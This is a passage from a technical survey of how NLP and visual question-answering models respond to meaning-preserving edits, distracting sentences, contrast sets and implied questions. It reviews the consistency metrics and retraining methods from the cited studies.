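Automatic paraphrases often change the meaning, and people are slow at thinking up the ones that trip a model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, therefore let a program propose rewordings and had people judge the results. The program translates a sentence x into Portuguese and French and back again, which yields many candidate paraphrases x′. It scores each one by

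S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

where P(x′ | x) is the probability that the round trip produces x′. Dividing by the probability of getting x itself back makes scores comparable between sentences, since a sentence with many good paraphrases has to spread its probability over all of them. The program keeps a paraphrase if its score is above a threshold, set with the help of crowdworkers, and the model's prediction changes.

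The program then turns individual cases into search-and-replace rules. If replacing "What color is it?" with "Which color is it?" changes the model's answer, the candidate rules include "What → Which", "What color → Which color" and "What + noun → Which + noun". The program keeps a rule only if at least 90% of its applications preserve the meaning according to the score. "What → Which" fails because it also produces "Which is he doing?". From the remaining rules, the program picks a short list that changes as many different predictions as possible, and a person removes any that change the meaning.

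The remaining rules look trivial. In a VQA model, changing "color" to "colour" made 2.2% of the correct answers wrong, and changing "What" to "Which" before a noun made 3.9% wrong. In BiDAF, a reading-comprehension network, ending a question with two question marks instead of one made 3% of the correct answers wrong. In a fastText sentiment classifier, changing "is" to "was" made 4% of the correct predictions wrong.

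These percentages are shares of all correct predictions, including those on inputs the rule does not apply to. If a tenth of the correctly answered questions contained "What color", a loss of 2.2% overall would mean that the new spelling changed 22% of the answers it could have changed. The cause of the errors also differs from rule to rule. The VQA model's training questions all began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how", so a question with "Which" was out of distribution. An error on such a question can occur without any misleading pattern in the data.

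Ribeiro and colleagues also applied the accepted rules to the training data and retrained the models. On a test set built with the same rules, the share of changed predictions fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for VQA and from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The retrained models could still be just as sensitive to other rewordings.

The next generation of models still had problems with small changes of form. In the CheckList tests, swapping two neighbouring letters in a question changed the answer of a BERT-large model trained on SQuAD in 11.6% of cases. Yadav, Harjule and colleagues (2026) tested four models of this older type on paraphrased questions in *Assessing Reliability of BERT-Based Models on Question Answering Tasks*. RoBERTa's answers were more stable, while those of ALBERT and DistilBERT, two smaller variants of BERT, were often inconsistent.

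### Irrelevant additions

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of SQuAD passages that resembles an answer to the question but isn't one. Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps:

1. Change the question's meaning by replacing words with antonyms and names or numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
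2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowdworkers correct the grammar, and three others throw out sentences that are ungrammatical or contradict the real answer.

AddSent then tries every approved sentence on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. When they added a randomly chosen approved sentence instead, the average still fell to about 47%. When one of their four main models went from a correct answer to a wrong one, it took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

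Jia and Liang call this failure overstability, even though the answer changes, because the models do not distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. In this report, the terms over-sensitivity and over-stability describe only whether the output changes, so a changed answer after an irrelevant addition counts as over-sensitivity, whatever the cause.

Words shared with the question explain much, but not all, of the drop in performance. In another variant, a search program built ten-word strings of gibberish from common words and words in the question, and average F1 across four models fell from 75.7% to 6.7%. When the search could use only common words, average F1 still fell to 46.1%. A program that can query a model thousands of times will find weaknesses unrelated to the feature being tested.

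Retraining BiDAF on passages with added sentences raised its F1 on AddSent from 34.8% to 70.4%, but helped much less against a modified attack. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used new fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2%, against 34.3% for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to discount particular names such as "Jeff Dean".

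CheckList's test with irrelevant sentences changed only 9.8% of BERT-large's answers on SQuAD. The difference from Jia and Liang's result is probably due partly to the newer model and partly to the choice of sentences, since Jia and Liang designed theirs to resemble the question.

### Irrelevant numbers in physics problems

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, test language models with physics problems in which they can prove that a detail is irrelevant. One problem gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the laboratory's floor area and asks for the kinetic energy. Their benchmark, DECOY, has 155 such problems, each in four versions that differ only in the detail. A computer algebra program solves the governing equation for the answer, here E = ½mv², and confirms that the solution does not contain the symbol for the floor area. In a few problems the detail is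 the unit, as when 200 W becomes 0.2 kW, and the program checks the conversion instead.

They count changed answers only as a secondary check. For their main measure, they compute the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer in each version, and take the largest fall relative to the first version:

S = max over versions j of [log p(correct answer | version 1) − log p(correct answer | version j)]

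A problem counts as sensitive if S is at least 0.5, meaning the probability fell by a factor of about 1.65 or more. On the kinetic-energy problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives the correct 36 J for every floor area from 10 to 80 m², so counting changed answers would show no effect, but the probability of that answer is 2.8 times as high at 10 m² as at 80 m².

| Model | Sensitive problems, out of 140 |
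|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 27.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.9% |

All three models are small by current standards, so the rates may not hold for the largest models. Only 25 problems were sensitive for both Qwen and Llama, so the weakness does not depend on the problem alone.

The largest effects occur when the irrelevant number is close to the correct answer. In one problem, the correct torque is 6.928 N·m, and the text also gives the torque of a second, isolated system. Changing that second torque from 3.5 to 6.9 lowered Qwen's log-probability for the correct answer by 10.0, while changing it to 10.0 or 14.0 changed the log-probability by less than 1. However, across the 100 problems with a distractor in the same units as the answer, the distractor's closeness to the answer was almost uncorrelated with sensitivity (r = 0.07), so the pattern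 seems to be limited to near matches.

The measure has its own weaknesses. In the torque problem, Qwen was wrong on all four versions. It gave the correct answer a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ before the edit and 10⁻²⁴ after it, a difference no user would see. These probabilities may be so low partly because the scored answer is "6.928 N*m" and the model writes "N.m". Taking the largest of three falls also inflates the result. If a model's four log-probabilities varied at random, the first would be higher than at least one of the others three times out of four. The threshold of 0.5 removes small fluctuations, but Mishra and colleagues did not measure the effect of changing only the wording, which would have made it clearer how many of the sensitive problems are more than noise.

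### Changes of meaning

A model can also be over-stable, keeping its answer when an edit should change it. CheckList reports both over-sensitivity and over-stability to names in two models that classify whether two questions on the website Quora are duplicates. Replacing a name in both questions should leave the label unchanged, but BERT-base changed it in 11.8% of cases and RoBERTa-base in 9.4%. If the name is replaced in only one question, so that one asks about the population of England and the other about that of Turkey, the two are no longer duplicates. BERT-base still labeled them duplicates in 35.1% of cases and RoBERTa-base in 30.1%.

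Programs are good at replacing names but poor at making subtle changes of meaning, because a program that could make them would already be able to do the task. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the people who built a dataset edit its test examples by hand. An example and its edited versions form a contrast set. The edits should be small, to preserve any cues in the original, and should usually change the correct answer. The editors don't look at a model's output while editing, because that would tailor the edits to one model's quirks. Editing an example took one to three minutes for most datasets.

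*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) gives an example from HotpotQA. One question asks whether Marsilea or Brabejum is the genus with more species of plants, and the other replaces "more" with "less". A model that has merely learned to answer "Marsilea" gets one of them right and would have 50% accuracy. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues therefore report a stricter figure, contrast consistency:

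contrast consistency = (number of sets in which every answer is correct) / (number of sets)

| Dataset and task | Model | Original test | Edited examples | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM, for or against a claim | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP, questions needing arithmetic | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
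| Quoref, questions about who is who | XLNet-QA | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |

The first two columns of scores are percentages of correct answers, except for DROP and Quoref, where they are F1. When each set contains one edited example, consistency cannot be higher than accuracy on the edited examples. If a model's average accuracy over pairs of examples is a, its consistency lies between 2a − 1 and a. A model with 80% accuracy can therefore have a consistency from 60% to 80%, depending on how often its errors fall in the same pair.

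The IMDb figures are close to the lower limit. Assuming that BERT's accuracy of 93.8% also holds for the reviews that were edited, a consistency of 77.8% means that nearly all its failures were pairs with one right and one wrong answer. With two labels and an edit that reverses the correct one, a pair has one right and one wrong answer exactly when the model gives both reviews the same label. So BERT kept its prediction on about 22% of the pairs, which is a direct measure of over-stability.

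Gardner, Basmova and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a wrong decision rule, but even a high score can't confirm a right one, because nobody can write every possible edit.

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) uses edited examples for training as well as testing. For SNLI, people revised either the premise or the hypothesis of each pair to make a different label correct. A classifier trained on 500,000 unedited pairs scored 90.4% on unedited test pairs, 74.3% on pairs with a revised hypothesis and 54.3% on pairs with a revised premise. A model that relies mainly on the hypothesis would produce this pattern, because its predictions would rarely change when only the premise was revised, even though the correct label had changed.

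With the training set held at 8,300 pairs, including edited pairs raised accuracy on edited test pairs from 55.4% to 67.1% and lowered it on ordinary ones from 77.8% to 73.5%. A separate network given only the hypotheses fell from 69% to 44% accuracy on the SNLI test set after training on the combined data, so the edits had made the hypothesis a much less useful cue. But the edited training and test pairs came from the same editing process, so, as with BiDAF and the added sentences, some of the gain may come from learning the editors' habits.

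### Missing information

How a model should respond is least settled for edits that remove information, because many models cannot decline to answer. Asadi and colleagues' tests without images and the word-dropping tests used to check attributions are extreme cases. If a model must choose one of four options, repeating its original answer may be its best guess, so the tester has to look at its confidence.

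The test is cleaner when a model can decline to answer. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage does not answer. One passage calls Normandy a region in France, and a question asks "What is France a region of?" Another question asks to whom King Charles III swore fealty, but in the passage Rollo swears fealty to Charles. A model that matches keywords will reply "Normandy" and "Rollo". About half of the 11,873 questions that Yadav and colleagues took from SQuAD 2.0 have no answer, so a model gains little by always answering.

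### What a changed answer shows

If a prediction changes after an edit, some property of the edit affected the model's output, but the change alone does not reveal which one. Removing "not" from a sentence also shortens it, changes its rhythm and may leave a phrase that was rare in the training data. To find out whether "not" itself matters, the tester needs a control edit that changes about as much of the text but leaves "not" in place.

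In an example with invented numbers, a tester rewrites 200 sentence pairs to remove "not" without changing the correct label. The classifier changes its prediction on 30 of them, a flip rate of 15%. The tester then returns to the original pairs and makes edits of the same length to other words, chosen at random, again keeping the label. This time 24 predictions change, or 12%. Most of the 15% flip rate therefore reflects general fragility to edits, and only the difference of 3 percentage points could be due to "not".

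Even that difference is uncertain. Both edits start from the same pairs, so pairs that flip under both don't show which edit matters more. If 14 pairs flip under both, then 16 flip only after the targeted edit and 10 only after the control edit. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in three. With 1,000 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 80 to 50, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred.

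In CheckList's tests from late 2019, replacing one place name with another in tweets changed 20.8% of the predictions of Google's commercial sentiment model and 14.8% of those of Amazon's. Adding a random link or user name changed 13.4% of Google's predictions and 24.8% of Amazon's. The place-name result is therefore no evidence that Amazon's model depends especially on places. For Google's model, replacing place names changed about 7 percentage points more predictions than adding a link or user name did, though adding a link is an imperfect control for replacing a word.

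Swapping two names in a passage can help isolate the cause of a model's errors. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues gave BERT-large passages of the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man in 89.1% of cases. When the names were swapped, so that the man was the doctor, it was wrong in only 3.2%. The sentence structure was the same in both cases, so difficulty with negation cannot explain the gap. For "secretary" the pattern reversed, and the model was wrong in 4.0% of cases when the woman was the secretary and 60.5% when the man was. This rules out a general preference for male names and leaves an association between gender and occupation as the explanation.

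*BeliefSim* (Borah, Khan et al., 2026) had language models predict whether a person would believe a given claim, then swapped one attribute of the person, such as rural for urban, and counted the changed predictions. Some of these flips are legitimate, because rural and urban people may differ in what they believe. The study therefore also used claims on which the groups had given matching judgements. The attribute does not help predict belief in those claims, so a high flip rate on them suggests a stereotype. Across the tests, Mistral-7B changed its predictions least often, and the Llama and DeepSeek models tested, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, changed theirs considerably more.

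### Edits that change the correct answer by accident

These rates assume that each edit did what the tester intended. If a share e of supposedly meaning-preserving edits change the correct answer, a perfect model will have a flip rate of e and look over-sensitive. A perfect model will look over-stable if edits meant to change the correct answer leave it the same.

Such errors are common when a program does the editing. Experts who reviewed 20 VQA rules that had passed the 90% filter accepted only 8.69 on average as preserving the meaning, compared with 17.32 of 20 for sentiment. Without the human review, Ribeiro and colleagues would have counted many sensible changes of answer as bugs. Adding sentences is safer. Jia and Liang checked 100 cases in which an added sentence had fooled a version of BiDAF. In one, the sentence could pass for an answer to the question, because the program had replaced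 "Muslim" with "Islamic".

Researchers can also test people on the perturbed examples. Adding one randomly chosen sentence to each passage lowered human F1 on SQuAD from 92.6% to 89.2%. On the IMDb contrast set, people lost 0.4 points and BERT lost 9.6, so ambiguous edits can explain very little of BERT's loss. On the Quoref contrast set, people lost 6.8 points and XLNet-QA lost 15.1, so nearly half of the model's loss might come from edited questions that are harder or less clear than the originals.

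The algebraic proof in DECOY removes this uncertainty for the equation but not for the English sentence around it. A reader has to accept that a wrench in "an adjacent workshop" has no effect on the first system, and Mishra and colleagues have not yet done their planned check of whether people read each detail as irrelevant. In ordinary language, even an edit whose effect seems obvious can change the meaning in an unintended way. One CheckList test adds a compliment such as "You are brilliant." to tweets about airlines and counts a failure if the predicted sentiment becomes clearly more negative. After a complaint about a cancelled flight, most readers would take the compliment as sarcasm, so a more negative prediction would be correct.

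## Consistency between answers to related questions

After a question is edited, someone has to judge whether the correct answer has changed. For some pairs of questions, this judgment is unnecessary because the answer to one implies the answer to the other. If the answer to "What color is the rose?" is "red", the answer to "Is the rose red?" has to be "yes", whatever the picture looks like. In *Are Red Roses Red?*, Ribeiro and colleagues used such pairs to build an automatic test for VQA and reading comprehension.

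They write an example as (c, q, a), where c is the context (an image or a passage), q the question and a the answer. An implication has the form

(c, q, a) → (c, q′, a′)

and means that if a is the right answer to q, then a′ is the right answer to q′ in the same context. The new question q′ is an implied question. Ribeiro and colleagues use only the original questions that a model answers correctly, and compute

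answer consistency = (number of implied questions to which the model answers a′) / (number of implied questions)

A model therefore loses nothing here for getting an original question wrong, since ordinary accuracy already covers that.

### Generating the questions

Their program uses a dependency parser, which finds a sentence's main verb, subject and object. For VQA, the program merges the question and answer into a statement, then turns that into a yes/no question, so "Who painted the wall? man" becomes "Did the man paint the wall?" It produces three types of implied question. The examples in the table start from the question "What room is this?" and the answer "bathroom".

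| Type | Share of VQA questions | Implied question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical equivalence | 56.8% | Is this a bathroom? | yes |
| Necessary condition | 50.2% | Is there a bathroom in the picture? | yes |
| Mutual exclusion | 34.6% | Is this a kitchen? | no |

The program uses simple rules to generate the necessary conditions. For example, if the answer to "How many birds?" is a number, it generates a question about whether there are any birds. For mutual exclusion, it uses WordNet, a database of word meanings, to find a wrong but plausible answer. This is either an antonym of the original answer or another word that falls under the same more general term. A small language model then adds missing articles.

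SQuAD answers have to be spans of the passage, so the program can't ask yes/no questions. It turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "Zhenjin died in 1285", and asks about a different part of the statement.

| Part asked about | Share of SQuAD questions | What the original question asks for | Implied question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 29.3% | the year of Zhenjin's death (1285) | Who died in 1285? Zhenjin |
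| Direct object | 10.0% | the year Denmark became an EU member (1972) | What did Denmark join in 1972? the EU |
| Adjective | 29.7% | the first year of the Chinese famine (1331) | Which famine began in 1331? Chinese |
| Prepositional phrase | 46.1% | the recipient of a 1915 bid (Edison) | When did Edison receive a bid? 1915 |

The program finds at least one implied question for 67.3% of the VQA questions and 73.2% of the SQuAD questions. The implied questions are sometimes oddly worded, as in "Is the area on the top of the clock tower?"

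### Checking the implications with people

Ribeiro and colleagues took 100 implied questions from each dataset and had five crowdworkers rate each one. The average ratings for grammar, naturalness and correctness of the answer were almost the same as those for the original questions.

A second experiment tested whether the original answers really implied the answers to the new questions. Workers saw the original question and answer but not the image or passage, and had to answer the implied question or abstain. As a control, they also received other questions about the same image or passage. For example, a worker who is told that there are four zebras can answer the implied question of whether there are any zebras, but can only guess at the control question of whether the photo was taken in the wild.

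| | VQA, implied | VQA, control | SQuAD, implied | SQuAD, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 99% | 13% | 95% | 4% |
| Correct, of those answered | 97% | 77% | 97% | 50% |

For VQA, workers deduced the expected answer to about 96% of the implied questions. Roughly a quarter of all implied questions are mutual-exclusion questions, so the sample probably included about 24 of them. Even if all four questions that workers failed on were of this type, only about one in six mutual-exclusion questions would be faulty.

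The SQuAD check can count a model as inconsistent for giving a reasonable answer. In one passage, Tesla moves to Budapest in 1881 to work under Ferenc Puskás at the Budapest Telephone Exchange. The program turns the question of where Tesla worked into "Who worked for the Budapest Telephone Exchange in 1881?", with "Tesla" as the expected answer. But "Ferenc Puskás" is also a reasonable answer. Workers who don't see the passage can't tell that there is a second correct answer.

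### Results and the model that always says "yes"

The three VQA models date from 2017 and 2018. SAAA is a fairly simple baseline, Count has a module for counting objects, and BAN is a more elaborate network. The last row is calculated for an imaginary model that does well on open questions but answers "yes" to every yes/no question.

| Model | Accuracy | Logical equivalence | Necessary condition | Mutual exclusion | Average consistency |
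|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA | 61.5% | 76.6% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 72.7% |
| Count | 65.2% | 81.2% | 92.0% | 42.8% | 75.0% |
| BAN | 64.5% | 73.1% | 87.3% | 50.4% | 72.5% |
| Always "yes" | | 100% | 100% | 0% | about 75% |

The imaginary model gets full marks on two types because, as Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *IQ-VQA*, point out about questions from the same generator, "yes" is the correct answer to every question of those types. Its average depends on how common each type is. Using the shares of VQA questions given above,

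(56.8 + 50.2) / (56.8 + 50.2 + 34.6) = 75.6%

The same weights reproduce the three published averages to within 0.7 points, so the estimate should be close. A model whose output did not depend on the content of yes/no questions would score about as well as the best of the three real models. An average consistency of 75% is therefore much less impressive than it sounds, and the average is a poor basis for comparing models.

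A better summary compares how often a model says "yes" when it should with how often it says "yes" when it should not. If we treat every failure on mutual exclusion as a "yes", the difference is

separation = logical equivalence + mutual exclusion − 100

Always saying "yes" or tossing a coin gives a separation of 0, and a perfect model scores 100. SAAA scores 18.9, Count 24.0 and BAN 23.5, so the content affects their answers only a little. These figures are approximate because the two types cover partly different original questions.

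The choice of summary measure can reverse a comparison between models. Goel and colleagues trained their own BAN, which scored 67.1% on logical equivalence, 77.6% on necessary conditions and 61.1% on mutual exclusion. Its average consistency is 69.0%, below the earlier BAN's 72.5%, because it answers "yes" less often. But its separation is higher, at 28.2 against 23.5, so it is better at distinguishing true statements from false ones.

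On SQuAD, Ribeiro and colleagues tested four networks from the same period and counted an answer as consistent if it overlapped at all with the expected one. Average consistency ranged only from 70.9% to 72.9%. These figures are easier to interpret because a model cannot answer "yes" to every question on this dataset.

All four networks were least consistent on direct objects (65.9% to 69.3%). Ribeiro and colleagues mention that only about 12% of the training questions ask about the direct object, compared with 53% for the subject. Rarity can't fully explain this, though, because every network was second least consistent on subject questions.

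### How many birds?

The model Count correctly counted one bird in a photograph, but then answered "no" when asked whether there was 1 bird, "yes" when asked whether there were 2, and "no" to "Are there any birds?" No photograph could make more than two of these four answers right. If there were two birds, only the second and third answers would be correct, and if there were none, only the second and fourth would be.

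Some mutual-exclusion questions, such as "Are there 2 birds?", add one to the original number. Adding is safer than subtracting, because someone looking at two birds could truthfully say that there is one bird. Consistency on these "n+1" questions was 35.3% for SAAA, 32.2% for BAN and 22.4% for Count, the model with the counting module. A model that guessed without a preference for either answer would score about 50%, so Count must be biased towards the wrong answer. It failed to answer "no" to 77.6% of these questions, compared with 57.2% of mutual-exclusion questions in general.

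Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Numbers occur in 12.3% of the answers but in only 0.3% of the questions, so models learn to produce numbers without learning to use a number they are given. This plausibly explains why a model would ignore the "2" in "Are there 2 birds?", but not why it would then say "yes". A likely second cause is the bias towards "yes" that Goyal and colleagues found in questions about whether something is in the picture.

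If both causes are at work, the failure comes partly from unfamiliar input and partly from a spurious feature, the form of the question. A tester could separate them by asking about n, n + 1 and n + 10 birds. A model that ignores the number in the question should answer "yes" equally often to all three, while one that can roughly estimate the number of birds should answer "yes" less often to n + 10. Repeating the questions with a blank image would show how often the wording alone produces a "yes".

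Count's answers about the photograph fit neither cause perfectly. A model with a strong preference for "yes" would have agreed that there is 1 bird and that there are some birds. The percentages are better evidence than this one photograph, which was probably picked because the answers are so absurd.

### From a contradiction to a shortcut

A contradiction proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong. If the original answer is correct and the implication is valid, the wrong answer must be the one to the implied question. The score directly establishes nothing more. Concluding that the model used a shortcut to get the original answer requires more evidence, because the model may have understood the original question and then answered the new one incorrectly.

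The SQuAD example about Zhenjin shows what such evidence might look like. The passage says that Kublai named his eldest son, Zhenjin, Crown Prince, "but he died before Kublai in 1285". A BiDAF network with improved word representations correctly answered "1285" to "When did Zhenjin die?", but then answered "Kublai" to "Who died in 1285?"

Two crude rules would produce this pair of answers. The sentence contains only one date, 1285, so any model that answers "when" with a date will choose it. "Kublai" is the name closest to "died" and "1285", so a model that picks the nearest name will choose it. But the second question is also harder, because it requires working out that "he" means Zhenjin, which the first does not. A model with a real but limited understanding of the sentence could fail in the same way.

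Changing the passage would help to decide between these explanations. If the sentence also gave the year Kublai named his son Crown Prince, a model that just looks for a date would sometimes pick the wrong one. If "he" were replaced with "Zhenjin", a model whose only problem was the pronoun should answer the second question correctly. Implied questions can help locate a possible problem, and edits like those in contrast sets can then test a specific explanation for it.

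### Shortcuts that produce consistent answers

A model that relies on shortcuts can also have high consistency. Suppose a VQA model has learned that roses are red and ignores the picture. It answers "red" to "What color is the rose?", "yes" to "Is the rose red?" and "no" to "Is the rose blue?" If 70 of 100 pictures show red roses, its accuracy is 70% and its answer consistency is 100%. The consistency score excludes the 30 pictures that would expose the shortcut, because it includes only original questions that the model answered correctly.

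Asking questions implied by the model's own answers, whether right or wrong, wouldn't expose the problem. The model would answer that a white rose is red, then answer the follow-up questions consistently. Only changing the picture would expose it.

A shortcut can even be the reason why a model passes. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, tested fourteen language models of the generation of BERT and T5 on several kinds of consistency. They divide consistency into three broad kinds:

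- Semantic: giving the same answer to texts with the same meaning, including paraphrases.
- Logical: respecting rules such as negation, symmetry and transitivity. They add a rule of their own, that two texts with the same predicted label should keep that label when joined together.
- Factual: not contradicting known facts or the given context.

They place the implied-question test under semantic consistency, though its mutual-exclusion questions fit the logical kind at least as well.

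In their negation test, Jang and colleagues reversed the meaning of a sentence in examples where this should change the label, and counted how often a model kept its original prediction. BERT-base kept it in 87.2% of cases on BoolQ (yes/no questions about passages), 90.3% on MRPC (deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases) and 76.9% on RTE (a small inference dataset). The figure for SNLI was only 15.9%.

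BERT's good result on SNLI probably does not mean that it learned negation from that dataset and not from the others. Almost 68% of the SNLI training pairs with a negation in the hypothesis are contradictions. The test inserts "not" into entailment pairs and requires the model to predict a contradiction, so a classifier that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will pass. Jang and colleagues attribute the good result to this cue, but they did not retrain the model without it. SNLI is also far larger than the other training sets, which may account for part of the difference.

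### Retraining on the test's own questions

The simplest remedy for inconsistent answers is to add implied questions to the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues did this and then measured consistency on two sets of new questions. The program that generated the added training questions also generated the first set, and crowdworkers wrote the second, which had 3,277 implied questions for VQA and 1,027 for SQuAD.

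| Model | Generated questions, before → after | Human-written questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SAAA (VQA) | 72.7 → 94.4 | 73.0 → 75.6 |
| Count (VQA) | 75.0 → 94.1 | 73.8 → 77.3 |
| BAN (VQA) | 72.4 → 95.0 | 72.3 → 77.9 |
| BiDAF (SQuAD) | 72.1 → 79.1 | 68.2 → 70.9 |
| BiDAF with ELMo (SQuAD) | 72.9 → 81.2 | 70.7 → 70.6 |
| R-Net (SQuAD) | 70.9 → 79.8 | 66.5 → 68.1 |
| Mnemonic Reader (SQuAD) | 72.2 → 81.5 | 68.7 → 73.9 |

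Accuracy on the original questions hardly changed. For SAAA, the failure rate fell by about four fifths on generated questions (from 27.3% to 5.6%) but only by about a tenth on human-written ones (from 27.0% to 24.4%), so the models had mostly learned to answer the generated questions.

They may have done so partly through a new shortcut. In the generated data, every question of the form "Is there a ... in the picture?" has the answer "yes". A model that learns this pattern can answer most necessary-condition questions correctly without using the image. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the extra training data may add biases.

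Some of the improvement carried over to questions from other sources. On GQA, a separate dataset with computer-generated questions about real images, SAAA's consistency rose from 59.3% to 64.7%, while its accuracy fell from 41.4% to 40.4%. Consistency on human-written questions rose for six of the seven models. These questions included types the program never produces, such as comparisons, negations and numbers written as words. Starting from "double decker" buses, one worker asked whether the buses have two levels. But workers sometimes wrote questions much like the program's, so it is hard to tell how far the models generalised. A stricter test would leave one type, such as mutual exclusion, out of training and measure consistency on it.

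*Sunny and Dark Outside?!* (Ray, Sikka and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset called ConVQA. One part contains questions that a program generated from descriptions of objects in images, such as "Is the cup white?" and "Is the cup black?" The other part contains questions that people wrote and that take some common sense. For instance, if a pizza is vegetarian, it should have no pepperoni. Ray and colleagues measured perfect consistency, the share of question sets in which every answer is correct.

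Fine-tuning a standard VQA model on both parts raised perfect consistency on generated sets from 36.25% to 54.68%. On human-written sets it fell from 26.13% to 24.70%, but with 1,590 test images, a drop this small could be due to chance.

Ray and colleagues then tried a more selective approach. One network generates a related question, the VQA model answers it, and another network judges whether the answer fits the original question and answer. The VQA model trains on its own answer only if the judge accepts it. The best version reached 27.49% on human-written sets, barely above the starting point. The judge is unreliable, and when human-written questions were included, even its most confident verdicts were right only about 70% of the time. In one case, it judged the answer "street" to "Where is this photo?" consistent with a man wearing sneakers, although neither fact implies the other.

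Goel and colleagues built a system that generates implied questions from the VQA model's current answers during training. They compared it with adding generated questions to the data, and collected 30,963 human-written implied questions to test both.

| Version of BUTD, a 2017 VQA model | Generated questions | Human-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| With generated questions added | 93.1% | 74.2% |
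| With the system by Goel and colleagues | 88.1% | 74.4% |

The method that did better on generated questions had no advantage on human-written ones. The seven-point gain on human-written questions should also be interpreted cautiously. Each original question has one implied question of each type, so if the correct answers follow the usual pattern, answering "yes" to every question would score about 67%, the same as the original BUTD.

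### Consistent answers that are wrong

Ray and colleagues' perfect consistency rises whenever accuracy does, because all answers in a set must be correct. Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023), in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency*, count only actual violations of logic. They treat each question with its answer as a statement, so that "Is it winter? Yes" becomes "It is winter". If one statement implies another, the first is a sufficient condition for the second, and the second is a necessary condition for the first. A model is inconsistent if it accepts the sufficient condition and rejects the necessary one. Their consistency ratio is

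c = 1 − (number of violated implications) / (number of implications)

The ratio's denominator includes implications whose sufficient condition the model rejects, and these can't be violated. Suppose there are 100 implications, and the model accepts the sufficient condition in 60 but rejects the necessary condition in 15 of those. The ratio is 85%, while answer consistency, which considers only the 60, is 75%. If the model accepted only 40 sufficient conditions and contradicted itself in 10 of those cases, answer consistency would still be 75%, but the ratio would rise to 90%. A less accurate model can therefore look more consistent when measured by the ratio.

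Tascon-Morales and colleagues also train models to avoid violations. Let π₁ be the probability that the model gives to the sufficient condition and π₂ the probability it gives to the necessary one. They add this penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = −(1 − π₂) log(1 − π₁) − π₁ log π₂

If π₁ = 0.9 and π₂ = 0.2, the penalty is 3.29. The model can reduce it to 0.33 by raising π₂ to 0.9, or to 0.25 by lowering π₁ to 0.1. The penalty does not depend on which answer was right, so it can lead the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. The ordinary training objective has to prevent that.

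An experiment with LXMERT, a 2019 VQA model, illustrates the risk. Tascon-Morales and colleagues used a language model to detect contradictory pairs of yes/no answers, then reversed one answer in each pair.

| Version of LXMERT | Accuracy | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.10% | 76.24% |
| First answer reversed | 73.81% | 71.94% |
| Second answer reversed | 65.82% | 87.56% |
| Trained with the penalty | 75.17% | 78.75% |

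Reversing the second answer made LXMERT much more consistent but much less accurate. Because these were yes/no answers, the drop in accuracy means that most of the reversed answers had been correct. Training with the penalty improved consistency by 2.5 points and left accuracy practically unchanged.

Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, correct answers without retraining. Their method, ConCoRD, works in four steps:

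1. The question-answering model proposes several answers to each question, with probabilities.
2. Another model turns each question and answer into a statement.
3. An inference model estimates whether pairs of statements contradict or entail each other.
4. A solver picks one answer per question so as to maximise the product of the odds p/(1 − p) of the chosen answers, reduced by a factor for every logical conflict.

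In one of their examples, a model's most likely answer is "Tbilisi" for both the capital of Afghanistan and the capital of Georgia. In an illustration with invented numbers, the model gives Tbilisi 55% and Kabul 45% for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 90% for Georgia. The inference model gives a 90% probability that the two Tbilisi statements conflict, so choosing both multiplies their score by 0.1. Ignoring a setting that balances the two models, multiplying the answers' odds and this penalty gives 1.22 × 9 × 0.1 = 1.1 for Tbilisi twice, and multiplying the odds alone gives 0.82 × 9 = 7.4 for Kabul and Tbilisi. The second pair scores higher, so the more confident answer, Tbilisi for Georgia, stays and the less confident one changes to Kabul.

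On generated questions from ConVQA, ConCoRD raised LXMERT's accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6% and its perfect consistency from 36.0% to 40.9%. For ViLT, a newer VQA model, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.4% and perfect consistency from 48.9% to 54.8%. Mitchell and colleagues point out that perfect consistency does not count answers that are wrong but agree with each other.

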